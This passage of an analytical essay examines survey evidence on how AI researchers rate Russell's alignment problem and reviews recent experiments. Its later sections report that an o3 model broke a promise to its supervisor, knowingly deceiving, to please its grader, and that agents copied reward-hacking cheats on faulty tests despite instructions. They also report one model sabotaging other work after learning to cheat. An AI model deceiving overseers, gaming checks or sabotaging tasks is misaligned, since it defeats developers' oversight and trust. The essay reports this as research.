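The participants' complaints better indicate which features matter. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk, and wanted empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers. By these standards, several features of the quotation in the survey should have raised its ratings. Russell is an AI researcher and expresses part of the argument in terms of *n* variables. The quotation begins by setting aside "spooky emergent consciousness", which reassures readers expecting science fiction. AI Impacts also left out the sentence about irreversible harm to humanity, the part most likely to annoy these readers.

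Other features of the passage could have lowered the ratings. It contains no experiment or example from a real system, and it uses the term "utility function", which is awkward for someone who trains neural networks and has never written one down. The references to the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas could have raised or lowered the ratings, since they make the problem easy to grasp but may also make it sound like a fairy tale.

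The claim that a system will "ensure its own continued existence" is probably the biggest obstacle. In 2016, AI Impacts also asked some respondents to describe the most important misunderstandings behind people's worries about AI, and 74 did so. Eleven (15%) mentioned the belief that AI will control people or be in conflict with them. Seven said that people are too influenced by fiction, six that people expect AI to be human-like or sentient, and five that people think AI will go outside its programming. Researchers with these views could easily read Russell's sentence on survival as another of these misunderstandings, although his point is that a machine would protect itself in order to do what it was programmed to do.

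Readers of the study also noticed that Steinhardt's posts hardly discuss catastrophic risk. Respondents may have agreed with the posts because they contain little to disagree with. The same could be true of Russell's passage if respondents focused mostly on the line about getting what you ask for.

### AI Impacts' own wording experiments

In other parts of the survey, AI Impacts gave different wordings to random groups of respondents. In 2023, the effect of the wording ranged from enormous to nonexistent.

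| What AI Impacts varied | One wording | The other wording |
|---|---|---|
| When machines will outdo people at everything | Every task: even chance by 2047 | Every occupation: even chance by 2116 |
| How respondents give a forecast for every task | They name a year for each probability: even chance in 17 years | They name a probability for each year: even chance in 34 years |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster | From "future AI advances": median 5% | From "human inability to control" AI: median 10% |
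| Priority for AI safety research | Four examples of such research | The same four and research on bias: no detectable difference (p = 0.564) |

The forecast date for occupations is 69 years later than the date for tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be no later. In 2016, when respondents gave probabilities for particular years, the median chance of success within 20 years was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations.

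The two sets of questions differed in more than wording. Only the people who forecast tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those who forecast occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work in detail may make full automation seem further away. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap.

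The comparison of 17 and 34 years shows the effect of wording more clearly, because both groups forecast the same event. Grace and colleagues found that people who were asked to give probabilities for particular years made later forecasts in all three rounds. Their main results average the two methods because they do not know which is more accurate.

The extinction questions are the most similar to the Russell item, because one of them suggests how the disaster would happen. Human extinction from failing to control advanced AI is one form of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. But respondents gave it a median probability of 10%, against 5% for the general case, in both 2022 and 2023. The 2023 averages were 19.4% and 16.2%, and the difference is unlikely to be chance, at 2.7 times its standard error. People seem to find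 an outcome more believable when the question includes a way for it to happen. Russell's passage describes what could go wrong in much more detail, and may raise the ratings for the same reason.

The safety-research test found no effect. About 665 people saw each version, and the estimated difference was 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.14 in one direction to 0.08 in the other. That rules out a shift of much more than five percentage points in the share who wanted more safety research. But the test only added a fifth example to a list of four, which is a much milder change than removing Russell's name or adding a rebuttal.

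Numerical forecasts are probably more sensitive to wording than ratings are, because a respondent can write almost any year or probability but must choose an importance rating from only five answers. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case from Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether they had first seen the odds of other unlikely events. The experiments show that expertise in AI does not protect people from framing effects when the topic is the future of AI, but they do not show that the 54% is wildly wrong.

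### Why the trend is safer than the level

AI Impacts has used the same passage and questions since 2016, which helps with comparisons over time. If the wording adds the same number of points to the results in every round, the change between rounds would still be accurate even though each round's results would be too high.

The wording may not add a fixed number of points, however. It can only win over people who would otherwise have said no, and there are fewer of those in a round where most people already say yes. Let *T* be the share who would say yes to a neutral version, and *c* the share of everyone else whom the wording wins over. The reported share *R* is then:

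R = T + c(1 − T)

The table applies both ideas to the share who called the problem at least moderately important. The 15 points and the 40% are invented.

| | 2016 | 2022 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported share | 70% | 82% | 12 points |
| Neutral share, if the wording adds 15 points each time | 55% | 67% | 12 points |
| Neutral share, if the wording wins over 40% of the others each time | 50% | 70% | 20 points |

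In the last row, the constant wording makes the reported rise smaller than the true one. A leading question can therefore make opinion look more stable than it is.

The wording casts more doubt on the trend if its effect changed between years. Russell became better known as a critic of how the field builds AI after publishing *Human Compatible* in 2019, so his name may have influenced respondents differently in 2022. A field full of newcomers may also be easier to persuade. Suppose the wording won over 20% of those who would have answered differently under neutral wording in 2016. The neutral share that year would have been 62.5%. For the wording to explain the whole rise, it would have had to win over 52% of the corresponding group in 2022, more than two and a half times the 2016 proportion. Such a large increase seems unlikely for an unchanged passage, but a smaller one could account for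 part of the rise.

AI Impacts' forecasts show that wording can affect results in practice. Between 2016 and 2022, the even-chance date for machines doing every task hardly moved, but the date for every occupation moved from 2138 to 2164. Both questions kept their wording, so the apparent trend depends on which one is used. Only 97 people answered the occupations question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so some of that movement is probably noise. The two extinction questions were steadier, and each had the same median in 2022 and 2023.

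### An experiment that would measure the effects

AI Impacts could measure most of these effects in a single round by giving random groups one of four texts.

| Text | What the comparison with the original would measure |
|---|---|
| The original passage, with Russell's name | |
| The same passage, credited to "some people" | The effect of Russell's name |
| The original passage and a rebuttal of the same length | The effect of hearing only one side |
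| One neutral sentence that describes the problem, with no passage | The effect of the argument as a whole |

Splitting each group in half would make eight groups. One half would use the present answers to the importance question. The other half would use a balanced scale, with two negative answers, two positive answers and "neither important nor unimportant" in the middle.

The rebuttal would need a well-known author too, or respondents might reject it only because they did not recognise the name. Yann LeCun's argument that designers can keep correcting a machine's objectives would be a fair choice. AI Impacts should also randomise the order of the two passages.

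If researchers give higher ratings after reading the original passage than after reading the single neutral sentence, some of them may have learned from a good argument, which is not a bias. The comparison would show how much of their reported opinion they already held and how much they formed while reading.

If all 2,650 people who finished the 2023 survey had taken part, each text would have had about 660 readers. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of eight percentage points between two texts in the share of readers who call the problem very important. It would have the same chance of detecting a difference of five to six points between the two scales, which would have about 1,325 people each.

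AI Impacts could help with the retellings by adding one question. It already asks respondents how likely the intelligence-explosion argument is to be "broadly correct", and it could ask the same about Russell's argument. The answers would show how many researchers agree with Russell's argument, which is the subject of Ord's sentence. One of the eight groups would still see the item exactly as it was in 2016, so AI Impacts could continue the series, although with only about 330 answers and a margin of error of about five points.

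## Do other answers and other surveys agree?

Other evidence largely supports the finding that researchers consider the problem real and important, but few put it first. In a 2024 survey run from University College London (UCL), 4% of researchers named alignment or control as their biggest worry about AI. Other answers in the 2023 ESPAI also suggest that researchers accept some parts of Russell's argument much more readily than others.

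### Which steps do researchers accept?

AI Impacts did not have respondents judge Russell's claims one by one, but some of its other questions come close.

| Step in Russell's argument | Closest question in the 2023 ESPAI | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will make very good decisions | When will machines outdo people at every task? | Even chance by 2047 |
| They may pursue an objective that does not match human values | Will some AI systems in 2043 find unexpected ways to achieve goals? | 82.3% say likely or very likely |
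| They will protect themselves and acquire resources | Will some AI systems in 2043 take actions to attain power? | Median below "even chance" |
| The result may be very bad for people | How likely is human inability to control AI to cause extinction or something similar? | Median 10% |

The questions about 2043 come from a list of eleven traits, which about 650 people rated. The 82.3% supports Russell less than it seems to, because finding an unexpected way to achieve a goal does harm only if the goal leaves something out. A chess program that wins with a move no grandmaster would have considered has found an unexpected way to achieve its goal, and it harms no one. Respondents clearly expect AI to find such methods, but their answers don't show whether they expect the goals to be wrong.

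Seeking power was the only one of the eleven traits with a median below "even chance". Grace and colleagues call it arguably the most sinister, because a well-known argument for extinction-level danger depends on it. This question is the survey's closest measure of belief in instrumental convergence, and the median answer was contrary to Russell's view, even though the question required only some systems to seek power.

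This may be partly because 2043 falls before the even-chance date of 2047, so many respondents may have thought that systems in 2043 would still be too weak to behave as Russell describes. The wording also matters, because "take actions to attain power" suggests political ambition, whereas a program that rents extra servers to finish a calculation is already acquiring resources in Russell's sense. Russell's claim about side effects does not depend on systems acquiring resources.

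AI Impacts also asked 912 people whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Sixty-one percent thought this unlikely or very unlikely, and 20% thought it likely or very likely. If users can't know these reasons, any solution to Russell's problem would be hard to check, which is consistent with 57% calling the problem harder than other problems in AI.

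Respondents disagreed widely about how likely humans are to lose control. Of the 661 people who answered, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points. Someone who answers 10% expects people to keep control but still has good reason to call the problem very important.

Researchers in a neighbouring field were somewhat less worried. A 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues (cited in the journal version of Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' paper, 2025) questioned 327 computational linguistics researchers, and 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. When AI Impacts limited its extinction question to the next 100 years, 41% of its respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The linguists' statement was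 easier to accept, since a nuclear war need not kill everyone and "plausibly" can cover chances well below 10%. Their lower percentage therefore probably reflects a difference in the people surveyed more than in the question.

### Is the concern a misunderstanding?

In 2023, 671 respondents also rated how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "to a large extent" (44%) or "almost entirely" (11%), compared with 59% in 2022. Only 16% of the 2023 respondents answered "not much" or "hardly at all".

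Many researchers must both attribute much of the public's concern to misunderstandings and consider Russell's problem at least moderately important, even though these views seem to conflict. In the survey, 55% held the first view and 86% the second. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so both figures describe the same population. They add up to 141%, so at least 41% of that population would hold both views, give or take sampling error. About 335 people should have answered both questions, so the anonymised data could show the actual overlap.

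The two views are compatible because the question is about "people's concerns" in general, not Russell's. If many people fear nuclear power because they think a reactor can explode like an atomic bomb, an engineer can call that a misunderstanding and still spend a career preventing meltdowns. The misunderstandings that researchers described in 2016, such as taking ideas about AI from fiction, were often of this kind, and Russell dismisses some of them too.

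Some of the conflict may still be real, if respondents who thought the whole subject was overblown chose "moderately important" to be polite. About as many respondents blamed misunderstandings "almost entirely" (11%) as denied that Russell's problem was important (14%), and many of them may be the same people.

### Do researchers worry less because they know less?

Severin Field's survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found a similar mixture of concern and doubt. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 took part. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

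Field also measured how well respondents knew four AI safety terms. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that share must be larger, since 37% knew at least a little about it. The alignment problem was better known, as 33% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

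But people can accept an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one percent agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs". This is more favourable to Russell than the ESPAI answers on seeking power, probably because Field's statement is about sufficiently advanced systems, whenever they arrive, while the ESPAI answers were about systems in 2043. The statement is not quite Russell's claim, because Russell's argument doesn't depend on a separate drive.

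Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), and its square shows that familiarity accounts statistically for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so concern could lead to familiarity. The sample also included AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme on the subject. They made up only 9% of respondents but could account for much of the correlation, because they know the terms and strongly disagree that the risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), their average was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for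 academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

Field then gave each participant one of four texts at random, including an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*. Participants had already given the answers above, so the excerpt cannot have influenced them. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing of the four, but none of the texts clearly changed anyone's beliefs. If people doubted mainly because they didn't know the arguments, reading one should have made more difference. However, only 87 people reached this part of the survey, and a short excerpt can teach only so much.

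Field's survey supports the importance rating with answers from similar people to a different question. It provides little evidence about difficulty. The closest it comes is that 35% of respondents agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. They presumably see an easy remedy that the other respondents doubt or are unsure about.

### Surveys that are mostly about timing

Two other recent projects are less relevant than their subjects suggest. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for its presidential panel on the future of AI research. According to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. A researcher who agrees could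 still think Russell's problem will arise with whatever approach does succeed. When asked to choose between priorities, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. This shows broad support for caution, but a company could achieve that balance by preventing fraud or protecting privacy, without working on alignment.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. One summary of the results puts the chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 at 23%, meaning that AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* argues that this summary misreports the answers. Even if the summary is accurate, the forecast is relevant to how urgent Russell's problem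 is, not to whether it is real or hard.

### Alignment in a list of issues

Support looks weaker when researchers rate alignment alongside other problems. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors, 17% of those contacted, conducted in September and October 2019. The survey asked how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully over the next ten years. Each respondent rated five randomly chosen issues from 0 ("not at all important") to 3 ("very important").

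One issue was making sure that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". The 156 researchers who rated it gave it an average of 2.35, between "somewhat" and "very" important, but it ranked tenth of the 13 issues.

| Issue | Researchers' average |
|---|---|
| Bias in criminal justice | 2.59 |
| Safety of self-driving vehicles | 2.58 |
| Critical failures of AI systems | 2.57 |
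| Data privacy | 2.55 |
| Safe, trustworthy and aligned AI | 2.35 |
| Job losses | 2.27 |
| Competition between the US and China | 1.77 |

The exact rank is uncertain because the average for alignment has a margin of error of about 0.12 and several other issues had averages close to it. In 2018, a sample of the American public rated alignment higher, at 2.55. Zhang and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant.

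The wording should have raised alignment's rating, since hardly anyone would oppose safe and trustworthy AI, but it is also vague. Researchers gave a higher rating to preventing critical failures, such as a power cut lasting several days or a trillion-dollar market crash. A badly specified objective could cause either of these, so some researchers may care more about the consequences of misalignment than about the problem when it is named. The question was also about what companies and governments should manage within ten years. A researcher who saw alignment as a technical problem for a later decade could rate it low here and high in ESPAI.

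Still, the result fits the ESPAI ratings well. Researchers from the same two conferences called alignment important but did not put it at the top. The survey is less informative about the rise between 2016 and 2022, because its question and scale differ too much from ESPAI's to provide a comparable rating between those years.

The 2019 survey helps with a weakness in ESPAI's sample. Industry researchers were underrepresented among the 2023 respondents, and nobody has checked whether they rate Russell's problem differently. In 2019, their average for the alignment item was 2.38, almost the same as the 2.36 among academics. The groups were small (51 and 111 people), but there is no sign in these results that including more industry researchers would change the ESPAI result much. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave alignment an average of 2.51, compared with 2.18 for those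 with degrees from North America. Researchers with Asian degrees were also somewhat less likely than others to answer ESPAI in 2023, which may have slightly lowered its importance rating.

### What worries researchers most?

The result that seems hardest to reconcile with ESPAI comes from the UCL survey, which used an open question. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors of AI preprints and analysed responses from 4,260. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories by hand. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0% of answers and existential risk for 3.4%. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

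These percentages depend partly on how the team defined its categories. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment add up to 12.0%, more than any single category. This is an upper limit on their combined share, since one answer could belong to up to three categories. But combining the various forms of misuse and overuse gives nearly 25%, so concern about how people use AI is more common whether the categories are counted separately or combined.

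O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. Karanam, a member of the team, goes further in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answering the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey question cannot support that conclusion. Few hospital doctors would name fire as their greatest worry about their workplace, yet nearly all of them would call fire safety very important. The UCL result shows that alignment is rarely a researcher's greatest worry, which is compatible with 54% calling Russell's problem very important or higher.

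Opinions about AGI made only a small difference to what the UCL respondents worried about most. About half thought AGI was inevitable, and 5% of this group worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the rest.

### The people or the question?

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise ESPAI for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and for framing risk in a way that excludes other concerns. They direct this mainly at the question about human extinction and do not discuss the Russell item. The second criticism is too broad for the 2023 round, in which AI Impacts also asked about misinformation, inequality and biased AI.

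Grace replies that the UCL survey had a response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for ESPAI, and that it reports no attempt to measure non-response bias. O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. About 5.3% of those invited completed it, and the final dataset includes 4.3%. The UCL team also did not pay respondents, so they may have been more interested in the subject than the average researcher. That could have raised or lowered the share who worry about existential risk, depending on why they took part.

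The two samples differ in ways that could affect the results. The UCL pool included social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields, while AI Impacts invited authors from six technical venues. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that ESPAI leaves out the leading AI ethics venues. Researchers who publish there might well rank discrimination or surveillance above Russell's problem.

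But ESPAI's own respondents were also more concerned about other risks when given a list. In 2023, 86% said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. When the eleven scenarios were ranked by the share of respondents who chose "extreme concern", a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh, and AI systems with the wrong goals gaining power and reducing people's role in decisions came tenth. More than 30% still thought each of these two scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern.

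Differences in the questions therefore explain more of the disagreement than differences in who answered them. AI Impacts and the UCL team found similar priorities in different samples when researchers had to weigh one worry against another. The ESPAI figure closest to the UCL result is the 13% who rated Russell's problem among the most important in the field, and even those respondents could have given several other problems the same rating.

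## Does a statement from 2014 still describe the problem?

Russell's central warning, that a capable system may pursue something other than what people want, applies to the AI systems of 2026. His account of how this happens applies less well, because it describes a system that maximises a utility function, and nobody writes a utility function for a language model. Researchers now also use "alignment" for several different problems, so a respondent today may rate a different problem from the one Russell had in mind.

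### Who sets the objective now?

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his 2019 book, Russell calls the older approach the "standard model" of AI. In this model, people specify a fixed objective and the machine, such as a route planner, pursues it.

Developers produce a language model differently. They first train it to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They then train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its own answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as coding problems while an automated grader scores each attempt. The training program adjusts the model's internal settings, θ, to raise the average score:

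J(θ) = average of r(task, answer)

Here r is the grader's score, and the average covers many tasks and the answers that the model gives with the settings θ.

The score r plays part of the role of Russell's utility function, but the training program, rather than the model, maximises it. The model only has to behave in ways that score well. It will still work if developers remove the grader after training, so whatever guides its behaviour then is something it has learned and nobody wrote down.

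When AI Impacts cut Russell's clause about a human designer specifying the utility function, it made the passage more applicable today, probably without meaning to. Without that clause, a respondent can take "utility function" to mean the training score. On that reading, Russell's first numbered point still holds, because the score is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. For example, a developer wants a program that works, but the grader may check only whether it passes certain tests. If the tests miss a case, the score omits something the developer cares about, just as the irrigation system's score omits the fish.

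### What the passage leaves out

A system can also learn the wrong goal when its objective is correct, a problem that Russell's passage doesn't mention. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing system that received a reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. The reward correctly described what the designers wanted, so correcting the objective could not have helped.

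The passage also treats "the values of the human race" as a single target. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that people should instead ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve that. In LaCroix's account, misalignment can come from a badly specified objective, from people's inability to see what the system is doing, or from conflict between the people it affects. For example, software that sets rents for a landlord may have exactly the objective the landlord wants, and the landlord may understand every decision, but the tenants can still be worse off. Russell doesn't explain in the passage how to weigh the tenants' interests against the landlord's.

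Russell has answered critics who ask whose values he would put into machines. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he explains that he does not want to install a single moral code, and that he uses "value" in its technical sense, for how desirable anything is, including a pizza. That clears up a misunderstanding, but people's values can still conflict in this sense, as when a landlord and tenants want different rents.

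The 2014 statement does not cover misuse. A system that helps a criminal engineer a virus may be doing exactly what its user wants. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 73% of the respondents who rated a list of scenarios thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools deserved substantial or extreme concern. Someone who counts misuse as an alignment failure has to decide whether to rate the problem as the statement describes it or a broader one that includes misuse.

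### Three meanings of "alignment"

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, trace the phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016, the year of the first ESPAI, when it appeared in research on the risks of very advanced AI. Other researchers soon took it up. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, OpenAI used the word for more ordinary problems, describing language models that give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as "not aligned with their users".

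Jha and colleagues distinguish three meanings. "Task reliability" means that a system does what its users or developers want. "Social judiciousness" means that it does not create or worsen harmful trends in society. "Takeover avoidance" means that it does not work towards outcomes people don't want, and the main worry here is a future system that nobody can control. The ratings in this table are invented, but they show how much the answers could depend on the meaning.

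| Meaning | Example of a failure | How a respondent might rate the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A chatbot invents a court case | Very important, but easier than other problems because new models make fewer such errors |
| Social judiciousness | A recommendation system keeps people watching and divides them politically | Very important, and harder because people disagree about what is good for society |
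| Takeover avoidance | A system hides its goal until nobody can stop it | Among the most important, or not real, depending on whether the respondent thinks it could happen |

Russell's passage supports all of these readings. Jha and colleagues cite his later book under takeover avoidance, but they cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, which formalizes his point about side effects, under social judiciousness. His line about getting what you ask for instead of what you want could equally describe a chatbot that misunderstands a request.

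The meanings can also conflict. Jha and colleagues point out that making a model state fewer falsehoods would reduce misinformation, but someone worried about AI takeover may object that it makes a potentially dangerous system more competent. Two respondents who answer "very important" could therefore disagree about whether the same project is worth doing.

The survey item never uses the phrase "AI alignment", which limits this confusion. ChatGPT must also have brought chatbots to mind for many respondents in 2023, yet the average importance rating hardly changed. Either the new associations made little difference by October 2023, or their effects cancelled out.

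### Pleasing the grader

A model that behaves well in training may be pursuing what its developers want or only what its grader rewards. Usually nobody can tell which, because both lead to the same behaviour.

| | When developers and grader agree | When they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Model that pursues what developers want | Does what both prefer | Does what the developers prefer |
| Model that pursues what the grader rewards | Does what both prefer | Does what the grader prefers |

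Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a disagreement between the grader and OpenAI's leaders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on made-up memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. The team then gave both copies a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task.

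| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. It sometimes understood what people wanted. In one case it described the plan as "explicit deception" in its written reasoning and broke the promise anyway.

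The team also created disagreements about coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Later versions of the model sided more with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The model's choices changed much less in disagreements that did not involve the grader, so it had not just become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

These results support an updated version of Russell's first point, that training on a score can produce a system that pursues the score at people's expense. But they come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and they do not show how o3 would have behaved after safety training. The made-up documents may also have changed the models in ways the team did not intend.

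### Cheating that spreads between agents

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing the intended task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied it in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. Agents had instructions not to write code to get around particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

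Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Ninety-four percent of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

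These agents did something their instructions had explicitly forbidden, because an automatic check would accept it. The genie in Russell's passage, by contrast, grants the wish as worded. "What you ask for" now includes both the words of the request and the score, and a system can pursue the score even when that means disobeying the words.

The rates depend heavily on the setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used one OpenAI model for most of them, and tested only programming problems. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid varied what the agents saw but not how developers had trained them, so the experiments cannot show where the tendency comes from.

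None of the evidence above tests Russell's claim that capable systems will protect themselves and acquire resources, so a respondent could accept all of it and still doubt that claim.

### Where the gap has narrowed

Other results show that better training can bring a system closer to what people want. *alignment is proven tractable* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that language models have disproved the older debate's assumption that nobody could convey human values to a computer. In 2014, a programmer had no way to define happiness in code, but a language model learns from text how people use the word.

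The post's examples include InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback. This training did more to make the model follow people's wishes than a hundredfold increase in size did. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

This weakens Russell's claim that human values are "very difficult to pin down", at least for everyday requests. But the post calls the problem tractable rather than solved, because users can still trick models into misbehaving and models sometimes fail without being tricked. The o3 experiment also shows that a model can understand what people want and still do something else.

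Clearer information about the task helped in Vaid's experiments too. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, the share of agents copying an accepted cheat fell from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this but did not test the idea. He also cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

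Another remedy is to change the request so that it matches what the score rewards. In a 2025 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, described in *alignment is proven tractable*, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage work elsewhere. When the researchers told it during training that the cheating was acceptable, the sabotage did not develop. Højmark and colleagues consider this only a partial remedy, because it can still produce unwanted behaviour in other situations.

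### What the evidence means for the ratings

The experiments by Vaid and by Højmark and colleagues date from 2026, so they cannot have influenced any published ESPAI answer. They are most relevant to the answer "not a real problem", which 5% of respondents chose in 2023. A researcher can still think a catastrophe is far-fetched, but it is now hard to deny that AI systems sometimes pursue a score against people's explicit wishes.

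The experiments are less informative about how the problem ranks against others. Neither measured how much harm reward hacking does in use, or compared it with the harm from, say, unreliable medical software. They could also lead researchers to raise the value-today rating, because anyone can now study the problem on real models, or to lower it, because companies already have commercial reasons to fix the fault. The problem looks easier because a short note halves the cheating, but a solution looks harder to check because a model's honesty can depend on what it believes about its grader.

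### Keep the text or rewrite it?

Keeping Russell's passage preserves a series of responses that goes back to 2016. AI Impacts values that continuity. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 it asked again about every task from the first survey, including any the team thought AI could already do. But if researchers come to read the passage differently, they may be answering a different question even though the wording is the same.

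A new passage could be closer to the systems that respondents work on if it described a training score instead of a utility function and added that a model may learn a goal different from the score. But if the ratings then rose, it would be unclear whether researchers had become more concerned or the new text was more persuasive. The new text could plausibly be more persuasive, since the researchers in the study by Gates and Burns wanted more empirical evidence in texts about AI risk.

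AI Impacts can avoid choosing between the texts by giving each to a random half of respondents, as it did in 2023 with the old and new versions of its safety-research question.

Splitting the 1,322 people who answered the importance question in 2023 evenly between the two texts would have continued the existing trend and started a new one, with only a modest loss of precision. Each text would have had 661 respondents. For a result of 54%, the margin of error on the original text would have grown from 2.7 to 3.8 percentage points, and a difference of about 5.4 points between the texts would have been statistically significant.

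If AI Impacts later dropped the original, it could still estimate what that text would have shown. Let O₁ and N₁ be the results for the original and new texts in the round that used both, and N₂ the result for the new text in the next round. Then:

estimated O₂ = N₂ − (N₁ − O₁)

With 1,322 answers in the next round, this estimate would have a margin of about six points. It also assumes that the gap between the texts stays the same, so AI Impacts would do better to use both for several rounds. These invented results show why:

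| | Original text | New text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round with both | 54% | 60% | 6 points |
| Second round with both | 48% | 60% | 12 points |

If AI Impacts had used only the original text, it would have reported a fall in concern. But the result for the new text held steady, which suggests that the 2014 description had become less convincing. If the gap between the results for the two texts had stayed at six points, the old text would still have been a good measure of change.

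Both versions should have the same length, questions and answer options, and both should carry Russell's name, ideally because he has written the update. AI Impacts could then ask everyone which problem they had in mind and include the three meanings that Jha and colleagues identified among the possible answers.
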